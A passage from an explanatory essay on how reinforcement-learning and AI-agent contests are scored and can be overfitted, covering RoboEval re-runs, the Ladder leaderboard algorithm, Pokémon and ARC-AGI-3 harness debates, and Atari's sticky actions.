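| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.8 |

If 20 teams entered the MIT contest with agents that all had a true success rate of 85%, the winner would probably score about 91%. On new episodes, its score would fall back to around 85%. That drop could look like overfitting, even though no team had tuned its agent to the test.

The same thing happens when a team or an organiser picks the best of several runs, as under Procgen's best-of-three rule. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on controlling mobile robots, reports the best of three saved versions of each policy, with 20 real-world trials per version, and acknowledges that this biases its success rates upwards. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error for 20 trials is 11 percentage points, so the bias could reach about nine points. The *Submission Guidelines* for the BEHAVIOR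 Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks, forbid teams from running a policy repeatedly and submitting the best outcomes.

### RoboEval: three entries within 0.002

The 2026 RoboEval challenge had a much closer finish, which its organisers took steps to address. They based the challenge on the benchmark introduced in *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025). A simulated two-armed robot has to do eight tasks, such as lifting a pot, stacking blocks and closing a box. The organisers published 50 seeds per task, each of which fixes the objects' positions and orientations. Each team ran the official evaluator on its own computers and uploaded the results, and the contest website checked these by replaying a sample of the logged episodes.

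Larchenko (2026), who won the contest, explains the score in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*. For each task, the evaluator first computes an outcome:

O = 0.7 × success rate + 0.3 × share of stages completed

It then combines this with measures of how well the robot behaved:

score = O × (0.4 + 0.3 S + 0.2 E + 0.1 C)

S stands for safety, which covers collisions, slips and jerky movements. E is efficiency (short paths and little time), and C is coordination between the arms. The evaluator compares each measure with the median successful human demonstration. A robot that matches or beats the median gets 1, and one that moves its arms twice as far gets about 0.5 for path length. When picking up a book, Larchenko's policy succeeded in 48 of the 50 public episodes and scored 0.972 × (0.4 + 0.298 + 0.197 + 0.1) = 0.967.

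The overall score is the average over the eight tasks. Larchenko's policy failed once at lifting a tray, which lowered its score by 0.016 on that task and 0.002 overall. The top three entries were within 0.002 of each other on the public seeds, so one failure in 400 episodes could have changed the order.

#### How the winner trained and tuned

Larchenko started from π0.5, a publicly available model that turns camera images into robot movements, and improved it by reinforcement learning with the official score as the reward. The training also tuned about 20 inference parameters, settings that affect how a trained policy runs. They include how many possible movements the policy generates before picking one, how much randomness it uses, how fast it moves, and how many actions it carries out before using new camera images. In the final version, the policy uses new images after 7 actions when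 passing a rod from hand to hand and after 25 when closing the box.

Larchenko chose these settings by Thompson sampling. The program estimates how well each setting works and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Before each episode, it draws a plausible performance value for every setting from these estimates and uses the settings with the best values. A setting with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so the program still tries it now and then.

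This reached 0.85 in about two days, but on some tasks the human demonstrations limited further progress. To complete every stage of block stacking, for example, the robot has to hold both blocks in the air at once, and only one of 141 demonstrations showed this. Larchenko therefore wrote scripts that completed every stage by reading the objects' positions from the simulator, and used recordings of those runs as training data. The rules allowed this, though the submitted policy had no access to those positions.

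The scripts are specific to RoboEval, and Larchenko considers some of the stages artificial, since a person stacking two blocks wouldn't hold both. The rest of the method is less narrow. Larchenko had already used it in a prizewinning entry to an earlier folding contest, and parts of the model came from the team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest. This is better evidence of transfer than most winning entries provide, although all three contests involve robots handling objects.

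Larchenko made every tuning decision on fresh random seeds and used the public seeds only to produce submissions. When dozens of candidates differ by 0.005, the best score is often just due to luck, so Larchenko adopted a change only if it won again on seeds not used to choose it. The final policy scored 0.990 on 500 further episodes per task.

#### The re-run

A run on 50 seeds per task moves by about 0.005 in either direction, by Larchenko's estimate, so the public leaderboard could not rank the top three. The organisers ran all three again on 1,000 unpublished seeds per task, which they had fixed beforehand:

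| Entry | 50 public seeds per task | 1,000 unpublished seeds per task | Success rate on the unpublished seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko | 0.987 | 0.988 | 99.3% |
| Metric AI Lab | 0.986 | 0.982 | 99.1% |
| LocalModels | 0.987 | 0.978 | 98.9% |

Running 20 times as many episodes shrinks the standard error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The organisers also used the same seeds for every entry and applied a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of those seeds and recalculates the gap between two entries. All three gaps were statistically significant.

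The fall in LocalModels' score from 0.987 to 0.978 does not clearly show that the team had tuned its entry to the public seeds, which the rules forbade. By a rough calculation, an entry that fails 1.1% of the time will have about 4.4 failures in 400 episodes, give or take two. Each failure lowers the score by about 0.002, so luck with failures alone would move the public score by about 0.004, a little less than half of the fall.

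Such a fall would be unusual for an entry chosen in advance, but the organisers chose these three to re-run because of their high public scores, so they were more likely than average to have been lucky. Teams could also upload two results a day, with the latest one counting, so a team could stop after a good run. The final scores are not enough to tell whether the fall came from this kind of luck or from deliberate tuning. They show that 0.987 overstated how well this policy does on seeds of this kind, and that the public tie was misleading.

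An entry that was unlucky on the public seeds and finished just outside the top three had no chance to recover in the re-run. The differences the re-run established are small in practice, with the first and third entries about four failures apart in 1,000 episodes. Larchenko spent the last two days of the contest gaining about 0.01, and thinks this would probably not be worth the effort in a real deployment.

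### Neural MMO: a tie after 1,800 episodes

The organisers of the 2023 Neural MMO competition also tested the leaders further, but declared a tie. Neural MMO is a simulated world in which 128 agents gather food, fight and trade. Each agent receives a task at the start of an episode, such as obtaining a certain item, and the score is the percentage of tasks completed. The organisers tested entries on maps that entrants had not seen and on 63 tasks, few of which exactly matched any of the 1,297 training tasks.

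*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a final in which nine policies shared one world, each controlling 14 agents. The team Takeru scored 25.21%, Yao Feng 24.88% and the third-place entry 12.56%.

The final had 1,800 episodes, so each policy attempted 1,800 × 14 = 25,200 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.27 points for each leader's score and about 0.39 points for the gap between them. The observed gap was 0.33 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because agents in the same episode share a map and get in each other's way. After an extended evaluation, the organisers named both teams winners, which seems right. More episodes might have separated the two policies, but the difference would have been tiny compared with their lead over everyone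 else.

As in the MineRL contests, the organisers also read the code of the top five entries and retrained each one for eight hours, which protects against different problems. Four of the five kept their rank. The entry from a team called Mori did not, which the organisers attributed to instability between training seeds. They found no manipulation.

Mori's developer, Kun Zhang, had written that searching for favourable training seeds was a practical way to raise scores, even though it doesn't make the model inherently better. Whether or not Zhang chose the entry this way, an agent with a lucky training seed would probably do worse if it were retrained. Running more test episodes of the same agent can't reveal this, and retraining it once is only a rough check because that run can be lucky too.

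To limit this sort of searching, the rules also banned large sweeps through possible settings. The organisers warned that they would investigate any entry whose settings looked tuned to several significant digits.

### What repeated submissions give away

In the example of 20 equal agents, the teams had finished their work before seeing any scores. A team that learns from each score while it is still working can inflate its results much faster than it would by luck alone.

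*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboard of a classification contest, where entrants submit answers for a set of test examples. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant submits 500 sets of random answers. Each set gets about 50% right, give or take 0.8 points. By luck, the best of the 500 will get about 52.4%.

The entrant can do better by keeping the 250 or so sets that scored above 50% and taking a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines their small advantages and scores about 58%. It would still score 50% on other questions, because the entrant has learned only about the 4,000 answers behind the leaderboard.

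Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder. It shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If a team's lowest error so far is 0.20 and the margin is 0.01, the team still sees 0.20 after a submission with an error of 0.195. After one with an error of 0.182 it sees 0.18, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from most random submissions and can't tell which ones to keep.

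On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from such an attack can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by 10. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase multiplies the limit by only about 1.3. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically from the variation in the data.

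They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed. Its drawback is that entrants can't see small improvements, even real ones.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, showed that adding randomness to the Ladder gives a better guarantee, with ten times as much test data reducing the possible error by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.2. Both versions still need rules against multiple accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

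The Ladder would have suited Procgen's second round, where the organisers computed scores on secret games, but it would have been useless in RoboEval, where teams had the public seeds and could work out their own scores as often as they liked.

### Kaggle's good record and why simulators differ

Repeated submission has done less damage in practice than this theory might suggest. Kaggle randomly splits its test data into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during a contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted to the leaderboard, their public scores should have been clearly higher than their private ones. In most contests the scores agreed closely, and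 even among the best submissions the difference was typically under one percentage point.

Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or data that the organisers had not split evenly. One contest had about 4,000 test examples, but they were all brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples. They leave open whether the result holds on other platforms or for tasks other than classification.

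The problem could be worse in reinforcement learning contests than on Kaggle. Their tests are usually much smaller, such as 24 weeks of grid operation or 100 searches for a target. An episode may contain thousands of steps, but these are no more independent than thousands of recordings from seven people. Kaggle also keeps the answers secret, so limiting submissions limits what entrants can learn. In a simulator with public seeds, a team can test thousands of versions without submitting any.

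A simulator also makes the problem easier to avoid, because a team can generate new episodes for every decision, as Larchenko did, and organisers can generate new ones for the final. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) planned to re-run its top few entries on hidden test cases and base the final ranking only on those results. The 2025 winner scored 26% on both the public and private leaderboards, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, so at least that entry did not visibly overfit to the public cases.

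Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five robot benchmarks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, the closest equivalent to the Kaggle study for simulators. On LIBERO, the most popular of the five, they could prove from the published scores that only 19.8% of new records were statistically significant. They also redrew LIBERO's fixed test set with the same generator and ran three policies 10,000 times each. The success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so these policies had not noticeably overfitted to the original test cases. However, these were research benchmarks, and a contest with prizes may give teams more reason to exploit public seeds.

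In CALVIN, another benchmark, a robot arm must complete a chain of five tasks. New test sequences from the official generator again made little difference. But the official test always places the blocks in the same positions, although these vary in training. When the researchers let the blocks start anywhere in the training range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. A re-run like RoboEval's, which used new seeds but the same generation method, would have missed this.

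## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: contests for agents built on language models

Larchenko entered RoboEval with a model that could already move a robot, then trained it further for the contest. Teams that build on a leading language model usually can't retrain it, because the developer sells access and keeps the network private. Instead, they work on the harness, which controls which parts of the screen the model receives as text, what it can look up from earlier in the game, which tools it can use and what instructions it gets.

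Developers therefore tailor the harness, rather than the learning algorithm, to the game. Some harnesses contain nothing specific to a game, while others might include a route planner for its maps and advice on each opponent, much like AutoAscend's rules for NetHack.

A language model has also very likely trained on many of the Pokémon maps and guides that players have published since the 1990s, whereas the Procgen organisers could keep four games secret. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. It can make an agent look good at working out a game when it is partly relying on its training data.

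### Gemini finishes Pokémon Blue twice

In Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game, the player crosses a fictional region, catches and trains creatures, and has to beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model finished the game twice in a project called Gemini Plays Pokémon. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the first run took 813 hours, with changes to the harness during the run. The second took 406.5 hours with a fixed harness.

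The first figure is a poor measure of the model, because a developer who sees an agent get stuck can change the harness to help it. Freezing the harness prevents this, but people had developed that harness on the same game. This is a bit like tuning an algorithm on Mountain Car and then testing it there with its settings frozen. The second run shows what a prepared system could do in Pokémon Blue, but not how it would perform in a game nobody had prepared it for.

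Comparing companies was even harder, because their projects used different games and harnesses and may not have counted steps in the same way. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, while Anthropic's Claude took 35,000 actions to get through a small section of one. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives this confusion as a reason for organising a contest with common rules.

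### The PokéAgent Challenge

The contest ran at NeurIPS 2025 and attracted more than 100 teams. It had two tracks, one for battles between agents and one for playing through the start of a game as fast as possible.

In a battle, each side brings a team of Pokémon, and both choose their moves at the same time without knowing everything about the other's team. An agent has about nine options per turn, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. The organisers used the rules of Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator with thousands of daily players, but ran the matches on their own server.

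They rated agents with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a rating r for each agent so that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An agent rated one point above its opponent should win 73% of the time. Showdown updates its own ratings after every battle, which suits human players because their skill changes. The agents stayed the same during the evaluation, so the organisers could fit the ratings to all the battles at once.

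Specialist programs built on reinforcement learning or search dominated the language models in this track. One successful approach was to train a policy repeatedly on recorded battles, changing the weight given to each kind of data. Another was to run several searches in parallel through possible continuations of a battle. The organisers' own strongest agents, which also used reinforcement learning, were competitive with top human players but not better than them. They had trained on millions of battles, including many between agents.

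The speakers in NeurIPS's *Winner Awards & Lightning Presentations* (2025) came from five teams: Heatz, Hamburg, PA-Agent, Q and FoulPlay.

The language models had help too. The usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for them, so the organisers offered a version with almost unlimited time. The organisers' language-model baselines all used a harness that turned the battle into structured text.

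Three small models appear in the organisers' results with two different harnesses. One is a general harness that they built for reasoning models. The other comes from an earlier system, *PokéChamp* (2025), which uses minimax search: it looks a few moves ahead, assumes the opponent will reply well, and asks the language model to judge the resulting positions. The table gives each agent's expected win rate against a random opponent from a pool of language-model agents:

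| Model | General harness | PokéChamp harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33% | 41% |

The best and worst of these models are 20 points apart with the general harness but within six points with PokéChamp's, which suggests that the search accounts for much of the performance. With PokéChamp's harness, the smallest model also matched Kimi K2.5, a far larger model using the general harness. Stronger models could still do very well with the general harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used it to lead the pool at 91%.

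### The race to the first gym

The second track used Pokémon Emerald and ended when the agent defeated the first gym leader, Roxanne. The organisers divided the route into 15 milestones. They ranked agents by how many milestones they reached, then by time for those that finished, with the number of actions as a tie-breaker. The best human player they tested took 18 minutes, and average players took about 82. No frontier language model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness.

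Karten and colleagues accept that language models have been trained on a great deal of text about Pokémon. They argue that this contamination matters less here than in a quiz, because knowing which attack beats which creature is very different from playing a hundred turns against an opponent with a hidden team. Players also keep inventing new strategies, and the community changes which Pokémon are allowed, so old advice goes out of date.

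This is a good argument for battles but a weaker one for the race, because Emerald's map is the same every time and written guides describe the route. An agent that remembers a guide still has to read the screen and steer, but it doesn't have to discover where to go. The organisers could test how much this helps by rearranging the map, much as the MineRL organisers altered Minecraft.

Knowing the route certainly isn't enough for a fast time. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue:

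| Player | Game frames to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck near the start. Opus 5 took about four times as long as the record. That may be close to ordinary human play, since average players in the Emerald contest took four to five times as long as the fastest. But the games differ, and frames measure time inside the game, which may leave out much of a model's computing time.

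### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs abstract reasoning contests, tried to avoid contamination by commissioning new games for ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the design. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions on what the controls do or how to win.

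ARC-AGI-3's designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Apart from the easy first levels, the designers required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

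ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize uses one hidden set, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, so there is a small risk that the games leak. It reserves the other for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind, a precaution the Procgen organisers did not take.

#### How the score works

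The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed when they first saw the game. For each level it is

S = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To set h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they took and picks the one in the middle. If that person took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, so an agent can plan for as long as it likes.

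Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the score is

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + 3 × S₃ + 4 × S₄ + 5 × S₅) ÷ 15

Suppose an agent playing a five-level game matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. It scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) ÷ 15 = 32%, despite completing four levels. An agent can't make up for an unfinished level by using fewer actions than people on the others, because the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

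ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored only 48%.

### From random clicking to a competition winner

ARC Prize tested the format in a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The contest ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The time limits allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), so agents could try almost everything.

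The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those first. It completed 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, completed 13 by building a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. Both methods were sensible under those rules, but under the 2026 score, an agent that needs 1,000 actions where a person needs 50 gets 0.25% for the level.

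Entrants to the full competition had to publish their code to receive prize money. ARC Prize described the three leading entries at the end of June, all built on open models that ran locally. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, was first. Its new agent, The Duck, used a model with 27 billion parameters that explored each game by writing and running Python code. The harness dropped the oldest messages to stay within the model's memory limit. The team found that hand-made tools worsened the agent's performance, and credited its gains to better models and to showing the model pictures as well as text.

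The second-placed entry, Reki, kept more hand-written knowledge. When the agent had to fall back on exploratory clicks, fixed rules favoured small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. Such rules are specific to ARC-AGI-3's style of game, even if they don't refer to any particular game. The third-placed entry could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but this was switched off in its best run. Its developer warned that performance on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

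ARC Prize announced the final results on December 4, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score, although by then GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% outside the competition, on a different set of hidden games. The winning entries can run offline, so they cannot rely on calls to a commercial model such as Astra.

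### What the harness adds

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among commercial models on the hidden games, at 0.5%. The official harness gave models a short instruction to win and no tools. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones.

That month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues scored 95.35% on the public games with the same model, using a harness called Schema. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes how Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. A version with two Claude models scored 98.98%.

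Part of the 82-point rise came from keeping the better of two attempts. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Reruns can't explain a rise that large, so the harness evidently made a large difference. But the public games are easier, and anyone can study them before building a harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this with its own program, which scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. The program is comparable to the fixed policy for Mountain Car.

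Unlike that replay program, Schema works out the rules of each game as it plays. But *Schema* (2026), the paper on the system, notes that ARC Prize doesn't release the hidden games for general academic use, so the system's scores don't show how it would do on them. The same doubt applies to the 100% that NVIDIA (2026) reported for its AVO agent system with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30% for the model alone. The 30% matches the model's official score, but an outside company would normally have only the public games to test on, so the 100% and the 30% may come from different sets of games.

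OpenAI's experiment in July changed much less. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

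The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair if the Opus score comes from the hidden games, as official scores do, because under the official harness Sol had scored 5.5 points lower on those than on the public games.

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning and compacts long conversations. The newest results are:

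| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The September scores come from the semi-private games, so game-specific preparation by the people who wrote the harness can't explain the 37-point gap. The gap appears to come from memory. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard score rises from 38.6% to 62.7% as the model goes from medium to maximum reasoning effort, while the score with the adapter stays above 98% at both settings. The maximum-effort run also costs less with the adapter, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for Standard.

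The choice of harness affects which model ranks first. Claude leads under the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score with an adapter.

### Is the harness part of the agent?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it barred special harnesses from the official leaderboard because it wants to measure how well a system handles problems it wasn't designed for. If an engineer studies the games and writes down a strategy for the system, the score partly measures the engineer's skill. People tested at ARC Prize's testing centre get no briefing or tools, and some still complete the games.

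To support the rule, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University let the model search its past observations with Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

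The example doesn't quite support this, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked on either. The harness worked extremely well on one new game and not at all on another, so it is unreliable, but it can't have been just a set of tricks for the original three.

OpenAI argues that no evaluation measures a model in isolation, because someone must always choose what the model sees and remembers. Erasing the model's reasoning is also a choice, and an odd one for a model trained to keep it. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both use the two settings, so a test without them measures a setup that few customers would use. This argument is strong for those settings but much weaker for a harness with rules about button-like shapes, which nobody would include in a general product.

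François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, made roughly the same distinction after OpenAI published its results. He rejects harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He also accepts that companies may use different settings, if they report the settings and the cost.

This seems a better rule than treating every harness as hand-coding, though it leaves difficult cases such as the Duke harness. That harness searches a record with code, which would be useful in many tasks, but its developers built it for these games. In March, ARC Prize used it as an example of why special harnesses are a poor measure of progress. In December, Alexis Fox, who had led the Duke work, and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track with a very similar approach. The two decisions are compatible,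 since ARC Prize always said that harness research was valuable and expected the most general ideas to end up inside commercial models. Testing whether an idea is that general requires running the same harness, unchanged, in another domain.

### Tailoring inside the model

Rules about harnesses can't stop a developer from training the model itself on similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions, perhaps millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The model was clearly familiar with the format,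 even if the hidden puzzles had remained secret.

ARC Prize made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones partly for this reason, which makes copying the public games less useful. But a developer could still train a model on a much wider range of grid games, so a high score on the hidden set could come from a model that learns any new game quickly or from one that has practised thousands of games of this general type.

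A game's format can also make an agent seem less able than it is. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of text-based games, also reports a side test on five separate games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. The median number of steps per level was 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, so at least some of the difficulty in the originals may lie in reading the grid. The copies weren't exact, because some of the puzzles depend on spatial layout.

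Testing the same models in unrelated games would help distinguish broad ability from practice with one format. GPT-6 Astra's win at NetHack is some evidence that its ability extends beyond coloured grids, though its training data very likely included advice on NetHack.

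## How shared environments steer research once they become standard

ARC Prize can keep 110 games hidden because it still runs the contest. When organisers stop running a contest, its environments usually stay online for anyone to download, but nobody keeps a test set hidden any more. The environments may then shape research more than the contest did, because people who never entered use them to decide which algorithms are worth pursuing.

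### From task to benchmark

A researcher with a new algorithm has to show that it beats older ones. In an unfamiliar environment, that means getting the older algorithms to run and tuning them. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) describes how hard this can be when the code is poorly documented, the software it depends on has changed and computing time is limited. A standard environment saves most of that work. The simulator is free, somebody has already tuned the baselines, and earlier papers supply the scores to beat. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says that the availability of environments has greatly stimulated research. It describes OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's forerunner, which put Mountain Car and the Atari games into one library.

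Reviewers probably also encourage researchers to use standard environments. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) suggests that Atari games remain among the most used benchmarks partly because readers know them and can judge results on them. This is a guess about reviewers, but authors behave as if it were true. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 131 (91%) compared performance on benchmarks.

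Once an environment becomes standard, a choice made for one paper can constrain later researchers. In the 2015 paper that made DQN famous, agents trained for 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play. Other researchers adopted the same training length to compare their scores with DQN's, whether or not it suited their question.

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) complain that researchers rarely explain why a score on their chosen benchmark should predict how well an algorithm does on other problems.

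### How much influence contests have had

Research concentrates on a few environments. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) counted 66 environments in papers on imitation learning. Six of them accounted for more than 80% of all uses, while 42 appeared only once. None of the six began as a contest task. Mountain Car, one of the six, was used in the 2008 competition, but it was already 18 years old by then.

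We can learn little from counts like these about contests that had no lasting influence. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments since 2013, included a paper from 2017 to 2020 only if it had at least 50 citations. It would therefore have left out an environment from a 2019 contest that nobody went on to use.

The evidence for contests therefore consists mostly of individual cases. In these cases, contests passed on environments, data and opponents more often than new learning methods. Researchers ran DreamerV3 on an adapted version of MineRL's software, used AutoAscend's games as training data, still test power-grid agents on the small grid from 2019, and compare learned train dispatchers with the planner that won Flatland. One NetHack entry did become the starting point for later networks. But entrants didn't invent phasic policy gradient, which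 did well in Procgen, or the K-means clustering that many of them used in MineRL.

Organisers tend to make larger claims. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues were all Kaggle staff when they wrote *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). They report that entrants to Kaggle's OpenVaccine contest improved predictions of mRNA vaccine degradation rates by 25% in four weeks, and that the solutions also worked on much longer RNA molecules than those in the contest. The second result is the valuable one because it comes from a test outside the contest. They also report a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured contest, which measures how active entrants were, not whether anyone used the results.

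### Atari: a benchmark without an organiser

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games for the Atari 2600 console. It is an example of a benchmark with good rules and nobody to enforce them. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012) chose these games because they were varied, challenged human players and were made by outsiders with no stake in any algorithm.

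They also proposed a safeguard against overfitting. They tuned their own methods on five games, including Space Invaders, and then tested them on 50 others picked at random. Ideally, they wrote, a researcher would use the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

Testing on games that were not used for tuning exposed a weak method in Bellemare and colleagues' own experiments. DISCO, which tried to recognise objects on the screen, scored 755 on the tuning game Asterix, close to the 860 scored by a rival method, BASS. On Zaxxon, which was not used for tuning, DISCO scored 70 and BASS scored 2,069. Bellemare and colleagues saw a similarly large drop across the unseen games. If they had reported only the five tuning games, DISCO would have looked like a reasonable method.

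By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the suite, but researchers were not always keeping the tuning games separate. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that some researchers chose their settings using all the games, and some tuned for each game separately. Castro writes that separate tuning games have since become less common. One reason is that anyone who used them risked lower scores than a rival who tuned on every game. The Procgen organisers could run entrants' code on games they had kept back, but the Atari games were all public, and no one could impose such a test on papers that used them.

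#### Memorised button presses

The original suite also lacked randomness, so every game started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses.

Some of the suite's developers wrote a program called the Brute to exploit this. It stores every history of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It never has to learn what anything on the screen means. In an early test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

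Machado and colleagues fixed the problem with "sticky actions". If the agent chooses action a at time t, the game carries out

a with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action again with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then has a chance of only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of running exactly on time. An agent that watches the screen can adjust when a press arrives late. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

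| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on two of the five games without randomness, but lost on all five with sticky actions. Sticky actions also lowered the Space Invaders score of a simpler learning method that didn't exploit the lack of randomness, by 19%, compared with 90% for the Brute.

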